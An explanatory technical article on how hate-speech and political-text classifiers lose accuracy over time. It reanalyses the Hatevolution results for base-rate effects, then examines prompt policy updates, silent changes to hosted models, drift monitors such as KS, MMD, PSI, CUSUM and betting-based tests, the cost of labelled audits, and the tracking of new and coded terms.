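*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of prompted models on hate speech from different years. It covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Perspective API and several small open models. They were instructed to classify each of 3,000 Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022 as "respectful" or "toxic".

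GPT-4o had the highest average score, but its F1 on hateful comments fell every year, from 0.762 in 2017 to 0.603 in 2022. Most of the other models also scored lower on hateful comments over the period and higher on non-hateful ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models rely too much on older associations, for example by reading "gammon" as ham when it has become a political insult.

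This explanation is doubtful for GPT-4o, because its knowledge cutoff is October 2023 and every comment in the test was written before then. The experiment therefore can't show how accurate GPT-4o is on text newer than its training data.

### How much of the fall comes from the base rate?

If hateful comments became rarer in the test data, we would also expect F1 to fall on hateful comments and rise on non-hateful ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues didn't check this, but their published scores are enough to check it with a separate calculation.

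It starts with the worst model. FLAN-T5-small had an F1 of zero on hateful comments in every year, almost certainly because it labelled everything "respectful". Yet its F1 on non-hateful comments rose from 0.671 to 0.828. A model that always gives the same answer can't have improved, so the comments must have changed. For such a model, recall on non-hateful comments is 1 and precision is the non-hateful share of the data, $q$. Then

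$$F_1=\frac{2q}{1+q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

This gives a non-hateful share of 50.5% in 2017 and 70.6% in 2022. The hateful share therefore fell from about 50% to about 29%. (Two other small models that also scored zero in one of those years give nearly the same shares.)

GPT-4o's error rates for 2017 follow from its F1 scores and the base rate. Let $E$ be the share of all comments that it labelled wrongly, and let $F_h$ and $F_n$ be its F1 scores on hateful and non-hateful comments. By the definition of F1, the shares of correctly labelled hateful and non-hateful comments are $E F_h/(2(1-F_h))$ and $E F_n/(2(1-F_n))$. These two shares and $E$ must add up to 1, so the 2017 scores of $F_h=0.762$ and $F_n=0.737$ give $E=0.25$. Combined with the base rate, this implies that GPT-4o found 81% of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged 31% of the non-hateful ones.

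The last column of the table shows the F1 that GPT-4o would have had if those two rates had stayed fixed and only the base rate had changed.

| Year | Hateful share implied by FLAN-T5-small | GPT-4o, actual F1 on hateful comments | GPT-4o, F1 with 2017 error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 49.5% | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2018 | 38.4% | 0.713 | 0.702 |
| 2019 | 33.2% | 0.674 | 0.666 |
| 2020 | 31.7% | 0.640 | 0.654 |
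| 2021 | 30.5% | 0.631 | 0.644 |
| 2022 | 29.4% | 0.603 | 0.635 |

The change in the base rate alone would have lowered F1 to 0.635, which accounts for about 80% of the actual fall. Most of the drop can therefore be explained without drift in the language. The rest comes from false alarms, which rose from 31% to 36% of harmless comments, while GPT-4o still found 81% of the hateful ones in 2022. That rise could be due to chance. Only about 5% of the dataset is from 2017, so that year's false-alarm rate is probably based on around 70 harmless comments, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

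GPT-3.5 is a more relevant case, because its cutoff was September 2021 and the 2022 comments were new to it. Its F1 on hateful comments fell from 0.685 in 2017 to 0.525 in 2022. But the same calculation shows recall rising from 87% to 93% and the false-alarm rate barely changing, from 66% to 67%, so there is no sign that the model got worse. This is weak evidence of robustness, though, because the model was already poor at separating hateful comments from harmless ones in 2017, when it flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

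Yearly counts for the full dataset support a fall in the base rate. The 3,000 test comments come from a set of 15,000 that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) collected and labelled in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*. Attacks made up 51.9% of the full set's comments from 2017 and 38.7% of those from 2022. This fall is smaller than the one calculated for the test comments, so it supports the direction of that estimate but not its size. The size has some support because the implied yearly shares for the test comments, weighted by the number of comments per year, average 32%, close to the 31.8% that Haber and colleagues report for the whole test set.

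Haber and colleagues found most of the comments by searching for attack-related keywords or using a model to select informative cases, and added only 1,000 at random. The base rate therefore partly reflects how they sampled, and these results don't show that Reddit users became more polite.

The dataset is also poorly suited to studying changes in English political language. About 92% of the comments are in Indonesian or Malay, and fewer than 1% are in English. Haber and colleagues translated them with Google Translate. The "English version" in *Hatevolution* is presumably this translation, which may have lost any new slang. The label covers online attacks of all kinds, mostly on individuals, and all three annotators agreed on only 49% of the comments.

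### Replacing a word with a neologism

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* avoids the base-rate problem because it compares a model's answers to two versions of the same sentence. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of Reddit sentences. In each pair, one version replaces a word with a neologism from 2020–2023 without changing the meaning. Some neologisms were new coinages, like "doomscrolling", and others were old words with new meanings, like "ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles. A model that understands both versions should give them the same label.

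GPT-4o changed its label on 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models changed theirs on more than 10%. Perspective API changed its label on only 2.9% and also had the best macro F1, 0.707 compared with GPT-4o's 0.664. (A low rate isn't enough by itself, since models that gave every sentence the same label never changed it.)

It is hard to tell how many of these changes happened because the words were new. The experiment has no control in which an ordinary synonym replaces the original word, and some models may change their label after almost any edit. The results by year also give little support to novelty as the cause. GPT-3.5 changed its label on 12.4% of the pairs with neologisms from 2020, 21.8% of those from 2021 and 12.4% of those from 2022, although its training text ended in September 2021. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, the rate should have been highest for 2022.

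Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the models on four standard hate speech benchmarks, which don't account for dates, and compared these rankings with those from their two experiments. Most of the correlations were negative or close to zero, and the researchers conclude that static benchmarks are unreliable as language changes. However, all eight of the 90% confidence intervals include zero. For the yearly test, none of the intervals extends above 0.24, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely, but the data don't establish a negative one. Rankings on one static benchmark don't predict rankings on another very well either, since four of the six intervals for these correlations include zero.

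### The missing test of current models

The models in *Hatevolution* are old by the standards of late 2026. The obvious next experiment would be to have a 2026 model classify human-labelled political text from before and after its training cutoff, then compare the results. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test.

Several studies come close to answering this question. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026) uses 1,005 party manifestos from 2000–2018 for training and manifestos from later elections for testing. It includes an LLM that labels sentences as left, right or other without task-specific training. But the later manifestos were already in a research dataset in 2023, so a recent LLM may well have been trained on them. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) uses existing labelled collections to cover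 many political tasks, from protest claims to attitudes towards Trump. Such collections are often older than the newest models, probably because most take a long time to label.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) breaks down its results on 6,137 political claims by year and finds that performance was largely stable regardless of when the claims were fact-checked. This is mildly reassuring, but some accuracy was already too low to fall much further. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had a macro F1 of only 0.25 when it worked from memory.

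Other researchers are more pessimistic. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a way to build a historical lexicon of English hate speech, cites studies from 2025 as showing that foundation models consistently fail to adapt to evolving slurs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on tasks about the period after their release. Neither these claims nor the Korean results include an estimate of how much accuracy a current model loses on new political posts. The loss could be small where tone and context reveal the meaning and large where they don't, as with some dog whistles.

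### Changing the policy in the prompt

A team can update a prompted system by editing its written instructions, without building a new training set. If a nickname turns into an insult, for example, a moderator can add a sentence about it to the policy, though this only helps if the model applies that sentence.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested how closely models follow the definitions in a prompt by attaching each definition to the wrong label. The definition of a march, for example, might appear under "rally", so a model that follows the prompt should label marches as rallies. They ran the test on US news reports of protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos.

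The models rarely followed the new definitions. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, 11% of the answers on protest reports matched the new definitions, while 56% matched the original labels. For manifestos the figures were 3% and 30%, and most of the remaining answers matched neither. Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger, followed the new definitions for 24.5% of the protest reports but for none of the manifesto sentences in a smaller sample. Fine-tuning two small models on labelled examples increased agreement with the original labels by 5 to 29 points but didn't reliably make them follow the definitions.

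This is a harsh test, because real policies seldom contradict the plain meaning of their labels. Mishra and colleagues note that they didn't test new boundaries for a category, which is the more common kind of update. Their models are also fairly old. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 LLMs with human coders on material from 14 political science papers. Its result is more encouraging, since clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among humans and among sufficiently capable models.

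The two findings are compatible if written definitions work well when they refine the ordinary meaning of a label and badly when they conflict with it. In that case, the riskiest updates would be rules that contradict ordinary usage, which cultural drift often calls for. An example is a rule to treat a friendly greeting as harassment because a hostile group has adopted it.

### Adding examples and recent text

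Labelled examples affected the scores more than definitions did. For each text, Mishra and colleagues retrieved the 8 to 20 most similar texts from the training data and added them to the prompt with their human labels. Mistral's weighted F1 (an average in which larger classes count for more) rose from 0.548 to 0.774 on the reports of violence and from 0.404 to 0.551 on manifestos. The gain on protest reports was only 0.019. Randomly chosen examples lowered the scores.

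Most of the gain came from the labels of the similar texts. Mishra and colleagues also tried a method without an LLM, which gives each text the most common label among its retrieved examples. On violence and manifestos, this method achieved 74% to 93% of the gain. A prompted system that depends on retrieved examples may therefore lose accuracy over time much like a trained classifier, because its answers largely follow old labels.

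Examples labelled under an old policy can also keep a model from applying a new one. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral reassigned definitions for the violence reports but left the old labels on the examples, its F1 under the new definitions was 0.370. Relabelling the same examples to match the definitions raised it to 0.739. A moderation team that rewrites its policy but doesn't relabel its examples could keep enforcing the old rules without noticing.

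Recent text without labels can help too, at least with unfamiliar words. In the Korean test, one example sentence raised the share of correct definitions for post-cutoff words by 20 percentage points, and *KoNeoBench* (2026), another set of Korean neologisms, also shows substantial gains from usage examples. Kim and colleagues found that web search narrowed the gap between older and newer words but didn't close it. In political fact-checking, curated context raised DeepSeek-V3's macro F1 from 0.25 to 0.89.

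These gains are much larger than the gains that trained classifiers got from further pretraining on recent text. But the comparison isn't fair, because defining a word or checking a claim depends directly on the missing information, while many classification tasks don't. None of these experiments tested whether adding this month's political posts to the prompt helps a model classify other posts from this month.

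### When the provider changes the model

In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide for builders of clinical text systems, Patterson, South and colleagues use the term "model version drift" for changes that a provider makes to a hosted model. They consider it harder to detect than linguistic drift because it can happen with no change in the input. They advise logging the exact model version at every run, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends the same for social scientists. But a version name may not be enough if the provider changes the model without changing the name.

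Such changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. The researchers requested a single token (a word or part of a word) each time and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to it and its alternatives. These probabilities can shift even when the visible answer stays the same. The study found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because the weights are public. When the researchers asked two providers about earlier suspected changes, both declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

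*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes of a change: further training, a new system prompt, a smaller model trained to imitate the original, or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Some of these may have no noticeable effect on political labels. To check for an effect, a team needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of texts with known labels that it runs through the system at intervals.

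Let $S(m,d)$ be the accuracy of model version $m$ on dataset $d$. Version $m_0$ and the anchor set $d_0$ date from launch, while $m_1$ is the current version and $d_1$ is a fresh sample of posts with fresh labels. The total change in accuracy splits into two parts:

$$S(m_1,d_1)-S(m_0,d_0)=\big[S(m_1,d_0)-S(m_0,d_0)\big]+\big[S(m_1,d_1)-S(m_1,d_0)\big]$$

The first bracket compares two model versions on the same texts and labels, so it measures the effect of the update. The second compares two sets of texts under the same version, so it measures the effect of changes in the posts or in how people label them. The prompt, including any retrieved examples, has to stay the same throughout, or the first bracket will also measure the effect of changes to the prompt.

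Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 anchor posts correctly at launch. When the team reruns them a year later, 50 previously correct labels are wrong and 20 previously wrong ones are correct, which leaves 870 correct. On 1,000 new posts, the model gets 820 right. Accuracy has fallen by eight percentage points, three from the update and five from the posts or their labels. Without the anchor set, the team might have attributed all eight to changing discourse.

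The standard error of the three-point change is roughly $\sqrt{50+20}/1000$, or 0.8 points, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. Some models also answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so the team should run the anchor set twice on the same day to see how many labels change without an update.

The split has one weakness, which matters most when words change meaning. Suppose a slogan was harmless at launch and has since become a taunt. An updated model with a later knowledge cutoff may correctly flag the slogan in new posts but also flag it in the old anchor posts, where it was still harmless. Its anchor score would then fall even though the update had made it better at its current job. A team can check for this by running both versions on the new posts and comparing $S(m_1,d_1)$ with $S(m_0,d_1)$. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can keep the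 old version for this purpose. With a hosted model, the comparison is possible only while the provider still offers the old version unchanged.

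## What can statistical drift monitors detect, and what do they miss?

Statistical drift monitors are good at detecting large changes in what people write about. They are much worse at showing whether a change has made a classifier less accurate, and a word can change meaning without triggering any monitor that works without labels. Teams use these monitors anyway because measuring accuracy requires newly labelled posts, and few teams can label enough every week.

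### Comparing old text with new

Most monitors first turn each text into numbers. These may be word counts or an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor then compares a recent sample with a reference sample from launch.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time, such as text length. For every value $x$, it takes the share of reference texts at or below $x$ and the share of recent texts at or below $x$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

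$$D=\max_x\,|F_{\text{ref}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)|$$

If $D$ is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of that size, the test reports drift. Engineers can run it on each dimension of an embedding separately, but *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out that this misses changes that affect only the correlations between dimensions. For example, if people start praising a minister sarcastically, the minister's name and words of praise could each be as common as before but now appear together, and separate tests on the two features would not detect the change.

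Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. Let $k$ be a measure of similarity between two texts, with $x$ and $x'$ from the reference sample and $y$ and $y'$ from the recent one. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)]$$

The value is large when texts resemble others from their own period more than texts from the other period. The monitor shuffles the texts between the two periods many times and recalculates the value each time to estimate how large it could be by chance.

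A third method is to train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones. If it is right clearly more than half the time on held-out texts drawn equally from both periods, the periods differ. Engineers can also read the texts it most confidently labels as new. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) found such classifiers helpful for describing a shift and judging whether it is harmful. But the best detector in its comparison was a two-sample test that used a pretrained classifier to reduce the data to fewer dimensions.

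Most tests of these methods on text have been easy. *DetAIL* (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022) describes a drift detector that IBM built into a commercial monitoring product. After training on insurance reviews, the detector's preferred version distinguished them from news articles with 94.7% accuracy and from restaurant reviews with 81.6% accuracy. In a political deployment, the input rarely changes this completely.

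In *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023), KS and MMD detected drift at every level the researchers added. In one setup, MMD also flagged drift when they had added none. KS came close to a false alarm there too, with an average p-value of 0.05, while a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5.

Researchers rely on artificial drift partly because they usually don't know when drift occurred in real data, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* notes. Neither of the two text experiments includes a word whose meaning changed.

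### An election week and a changed word

A monitor can raise an alarm about a harmless change or miss a harmful one. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that whether a shift is harmful matters more for alarms than whether it is a covariate shift or a base-rate shift.

Suppose posts about an election rise from 5% to 40% of traffic in the final week, and a moderation classifier handles them as accurately as other posts. A rule that labels election posts "new" and all others "old" would be right for 40% of the final week's posts and 95% of earlier ones, an average of 67.5%. Any reasonable drift test would raise an alarm, although the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed.

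In the earlier example, a term occurs in 100 of every 1,000 posts, hostile uses rise from 10 to 70, and the classifier's accuracy falls by six points. Even a rule that recognised every hostile use and labelled those posts as new would correctly label only 7% of new posts and 99% of old ones, an average of 53%. If hostile and innocent uses could not be told apart from the text, a monitor would do no better than guessing. This harmful change is therefore far harder to detect than the harmless one.

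Larger samples make a test more sensitive to small changes, including ones that don't matter. The smallest gap that a KS test reports as drift at the 5% level falls from about 0.086 with 500 texts in each sample to about 0.006 with 100,000. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

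### Scores and confidence

A team can also monitor the classifier's outputs. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). If $p_i$ is the share of outputs in category $i$ at launch and $q_i$ is the share now, then

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Solozobov describes a PSI above 0.2 as a common industry threshold for drift. This threshold can be too lenient for moderation. If the share of flagged posts doubles from 10% to 20%, the PSI is only 0.08. In the example of the changed term, the PSI is zero because the classifier flags the same share of posts as before.

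Confidence is the probability that a classifier assigns to the label it chooses. It is attractive to monitor because one might expect it to fall when the text becomes unfamiliar. The main evidence on political text comes from *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2025). Bansal and Gangwani ran three existing sentiment models on 9,874 tweets from the COVID-19 pandemic and 2,405 Reddit posts from around the 2020 US election, all labeled for sentiment.

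| Dataset | Average accuracy | Largest fall in accuracy | Largest fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic tweets | 0.732 | 23.4% | 13.1% |
| Election posts | 0.809 | 15.6% | 7.7% |

In both datasets, confidence fell about half as much as accuracy. A team can't use this ratio to estimate a drop in accuracy from a drop in confidence, because it comes from two pairs of maximum values, which may not be from the same days.

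In their abstract, Bansal and Gangwani claim a strong correlation between the drops in confidence and the loss of performance, but the only correlation coefficient they report is −0.824, between confidence and entropy, a measure of how spread out predictions are. Both come from the models' outputs, so the figure is not evidence that confidence tracks accuracy. They also credit their method with detecting 100% of events, compared with 25% to 75% for methods based on word weights or embeddings. But the sensitivity they list for it is the 23.4% fall in accuracy, which they needed labels to calculate.

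The size of the drops is uncertain too. The election dataset has about 40 posts a day, so if the largest drop was measured on a single day, much of it could be noise. With a true accuracy of 0.81, the standard error for 40 posts is about six percentage points, and the worst of 60 days would fall about 14 points below average by chance. The overall effect size (a Cohen's d of 0.175) is below the paper's 0.2 threshold, under which effects count as negligible.

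Confidence can also stay high when a classifier has stopped working. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings of news-site comments, then added noise to the embeddings to imitate an update to the embedding model. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the same as guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Roughly three-quarters of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. The noise often pushed comments to the wrong side of the boundary between toxic and harmless, but it didn't tend to move them closer to the boundary, where confidence is low.

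Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as tiny, rotating an embedding by about one degree. Their formula for Gaussian noise gives a rotation closer to 30 degrees in 896 dimensions, so the experiment is weak evidence that small updates break classifiers. It still shows that average confidence is a poor guide to accuracy once a classifier has broken.

Changes in meaning are even harder to detect by monitoring confidence. A classifier with fixed weights gives identical texts identical scores. If people post the same slogan as before but now mean it as a taunt, the classifier will still label it harmless with the same confidence as at launch.

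### Why unlabelled text is not enough

The accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

$$A=\sum_x P(x)\,P(Y=f(x)\mid x)$$

Unlabelled posts can be used to estimate the distribution of texts, $P(x)$, and to observe the classifier's outputs, $f(x)$. They can't be used to estimate $P(Y=f(x)\mid x)$, the probability that the classifier's output for a given text is correct. If the correct labels may have changed, the same posts and outputs could occur with very different levels of accuracy.

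Solozobov demonstrated this limit on 1.37 million consumer loans covering 11 years. When the experiment changed only the loans' outcomes and not the applicants' data, the readings of four label-free monitors (of scores, features, entropy and confidence) did not change in any time window. This result was inevitable because none of the monitors used the outcomes.

Methods that estimate accuracy without new labels have to rely on an assumption instead. Importance weighting, for example, gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new data and calculates accuracy on the reweighted set. It assumes that $P(Y\mid X)$ is unchanged, which is false when a slogan has become a taunt. Leest and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. When the mix of customers changed, its estimate of F1 was off by 0.01 on average, compared with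 0.12 for assuming that F1 had stayed the same. When a data fault broke the assumption, the method did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.09.

Other methods use a second model. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) bases its alarm on disagreement between models and reports few false alarms for harmless shifts. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to track the classifier's errors instead of its inputs. These approaches make sense for unfamiliar text, where models with similar training may disagree. They are less promising for the slogan, because models trained on the same old labels would probably all label it harmless.

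A drift monitor that doesn't use labels can still flag a change in meaning if the inputs change too. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that such detectors rely on the inputs and the correct labels changing together. That assumption is often reasonable for political language, since a slogan that becomes a taunt may also attract new hashtags and new users, but someone would still have to read the posts to confirm that the meaning had changed.

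### The problem with checking every day

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once, on a sample whose size it fixed in advance. A team that runs a separate test on each week's data for a year has a $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%, chance of at least one false alarm. (Tracking dozens of indicators multiplies the problem, so their alarm thresholds have to allow for that as well.)

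Repeating the same test as new data accumulates also raises the risk of false alarms. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that this risk approaches 100% if testing continues without limit. In its simulations, the false-alarm rate was more than twice the intended level by 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments with no real effect and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Conventional tests produced far too many false positives, while a test designed for continuous checking stayed below 5%. Teams could instead divide the 5% false-positive allowance among all the planned checks, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that this makes real changes much harder to detect.

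Control charts are an older solution. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they become convincing. Suppose a classifier normally gets 15% of texts wrong and the team wants to detect a rise to 20%. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the classifier gets labelled text $t$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The running total is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-0.175)$$

where 0.175 is halfway between the two error rates. Each error adds 0.825 and each correct answer subtracts 0.175, but the total never goes below zero. At the normal error rate it tends to drift back down, and at the higher rate it climbs by 0.025 per text on average.

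The team chooses the threshold, which is the total that triggers an alarm. By a standard approximation, a monitor with a threshold of 5 detects the rise after roughly 115 labelled texts but gives a false alarm about every 450. With a threshold of 10, it needs roughly 300 texts to detect the rise and gives a false alarm about every 4,000. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reviews and tests 15 detectors for supervised learning, where labels are available. They include control charts and methods that compare time windows or combine several models.

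Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a more flexible test for labelled data. It computes an upper confidence bound on the classifier's error rate at launch and a lower confidence bound on its average error rate since then. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points. The lower bound is anytime-valid, meaning its error guarantee covers all times at once, so the team can check after every text. This guarantee requires a wider margin at any single check than an ordinary confidence bound would.

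### Monitoring by betting

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) present a method for monitoring unlabelled text in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. Earlier sequential monitors generally required engineers to decide in advance which kind of change to look for. The new monitor learns this from the incoming texts while still controlling false alarms.

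They treat monitoring as a betting game. Before each new text arrives, the monitor uses the previous texts to choose a scoring function $f_t$ that it expects to be higher after a change than before it. It then compares the new text $X_t$ with a calibration set of $m$ texts $Z_i$ from before any change:

$$r_t=f_t(X_t)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_t(Z_i)$$

If the new text scores higher than the calibration texts do on average, the bet wins. The monitor's wealth is

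$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t),\qquad M_0=0$$

where $\lambda_t$ controls the size of the bet. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1, the calibration average is 0.5 and $\lambda_t$ is 0.5. A new text that scores 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and one that scores 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8.

The 1 in the formula is a new stake added with each text, because a change could begin at any time. If nothing has changed, the bets break even on average and the expected wealth grows only by these stakes. An alarm threshold of 1,000 therefore gives an average of at least 1,000 texts before a false alarm. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts version, which adds up the wealth from all possible starting times, while the CUSUM version uses the largest of these amounts. With a finite calibration set the guarantee is only approximate, but 30 texts were enough in the experiments.

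One version of the monitor chooses its scoring function by training a classifier on embeddings of texts from before and after a suspected change. Another uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts. Zhou and colleagues tested both on restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The question-based version learned to score reviews by whether they mentioned the restaurant's ambiance or atmosphere. It was the fastest, ahead of even a fixed monitor given a description of the correct topic in advance. Embeddings worked better than questions on AI-written clinical notes, where a software update had changed the structure of the whole note.

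The questions could be useful for political text, since one might be whether a post uses a slogan mockingly. Zhou and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and it would work only if the language model recognised the mockery. Their method detects changes in the texts rather than losses in accuracy, so an election week would set it off even if accuracy hadn't fallen. The guarantee assumes that texts are independent and come from a stable distribution until the change. Users reply to and copy each other, and political topics change constantly, so a moderation team should expect more alarms than the guarantee suggests.

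### The cost of labels

A random audit avoids most of these problems. The team labels a random sample of recent posts and compares the classifier's accuracy with its accuracy at launch. For a one-time test of whether accuracy has fallen from a known baseline $p_0$ to $p_1$, the required number of labels is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

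For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842.

| Fall in accuracy | Labelled texts needed |
|---|---|
| 85% to 75% | about 90 |
| 85% to 80% | about 340 |
| 85% to 83% | about 2,000 |
| 85% to 84.5% | about 32,000 |

Many teams can afford to detect a five-point fall, at least occasionally. If the baseline is an estimate, the same test needs about 710 labels from each period. Weekly audits of 340 posts would take almost 18,000 labels a year, before allowing for repeated checks or several annotators per post.

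Overall accuracy is also a coarse measure when hostile posts are rare. At the German newspaper where moderators rejected 6.5% of comments, a random sample of 340 would contain about 22 rejected ones. If the classifier found 80% of them, the margin of error on its recall would be about 17 percentage points either way.

Labels from another model can reduce the cost somewhat. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few human labels with many from a model in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They calculate the error rate using the model's labels, then correct it by the average difference between human and model labels on the texts that have both. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the model misses a new meaning, but a worse model makes the estimate less precise.

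The test used a language model that answers questions, with one human label and 15 model labels at each step. The average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. A monitor using only the human labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and adding model labels brought this forward to about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the earliest alarm came at about step 450, about 170 human labels after the error rate had passed the limit.

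Changes that affect few posts are the hardest to find in a random audit. If a term appears in 0.5% of posts, a random sample of 340 will contain it about twice on average, and has an 18% chance of not containing it at all. Even if the classifier went from classifying all posts with the term correctly to getting them all wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, which takes about 32,000 labels to detect. Yet the term might be the main slur against a small minority, or a coded call to intimidate voters in one district. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about medical AI, where average performance can hide a decline for particular groups of patients.

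Sampling only posts that contain the term requires far less labeling. Suppose the classifier's accuracy on these posts falls from 85% to 50%. If the team labels ten of them and raises an alarm when the classifier got at least four wrong, it has an 83% chance of detecting the drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

It is difficult to know which term to sample. A random audit that contains each term only once or twice can't identify candidates, so the team needs an indicator that works on large amounts of unlabelled text, such as a change in the words that appear around a term. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes a similar approach for cases where labels are expensive. A first test monitors the stream without true labels, and the system requests them only when that test indicates possible drift.

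## How can new words, changed meanings and coded terms be tracked?

Software can scan millions of posts and propose words for a watchlist, but people who know the community have to check the proposals. How much work this takes depends on the kind of change. A new word is easy to find because it is missing from the training data. A familiar word that gains a political sense, such as "snowflake" for someone easily offended or "gammon" for a red-faced reactionary, is harder to detect because its spelling stays the same and it often keeps its old meaning too. Coded terms are the hardest because speakers choose them to seem innocent to outsiders and to get past filters.

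### New words

The simplest indicator is vocabulary overlap. If $U$ is the set of distinct words in the training data and $V$ the set in recent posts, then

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|U\cap V|}{|U\cup V|}$$

A falling value means that the vocabulary is changing, but the measure has two weaknesses. Larger samples contain more rare names and typing errors, so a team has to compare samples of the same size. The measure also gives a word that occurs once the same weight as one that occurs 3,000 times.

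Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, propose a measure that takes frequency into account. For a new text with $n$ content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), vocabulary drift is

$$D_{\text{vocab}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\log P_{\text{train}}(w)$$

where $P_{\text{train}}(w)$ is the word's share of all content words in the training data. A word with a share of one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the sum, and a word with a share of one in a million adds 13.8. Words that never occurred in training need a small assumed share, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. For a watchlist, the separate terms of the sum are more useful than the average, since a team can rank recent words by how rare they were in training and how common they are now.

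The measure ignores similarity of meaning because a classifier's output often changes with word choice, even when the meaning is close. It therefore counts "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" as very different.

Some new words are easier to recognise than others because people build them from familiar parts. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied the in-group vocabulary of two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. Of 1,401 in-group words that an expert confirmed on Incels, 570 contained one of seven recurring elements, such as "maxx" or "pill". Language models recognised these words as in-group language more easily than other in-group words, but were not noticeably better at defining them.

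### A familiar word with an added sense

To detect a change of meaning, researchers usually compare the contexts in which a word appears. A language model can compute a contextual embedding for each occurrence of a word, which depends on the words around it. If $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are the embeddings of a word's occurrences in the old texts and $v_1,\dots,v_m$ those in the new texts, the average distance between the two periods is

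$$d(\text{old},\text{new})=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-\cos(u_i,v_j)\big)$$

The semantic drift metric of Chang and colleagues applies this distance to each content word in a new text and takes the average.

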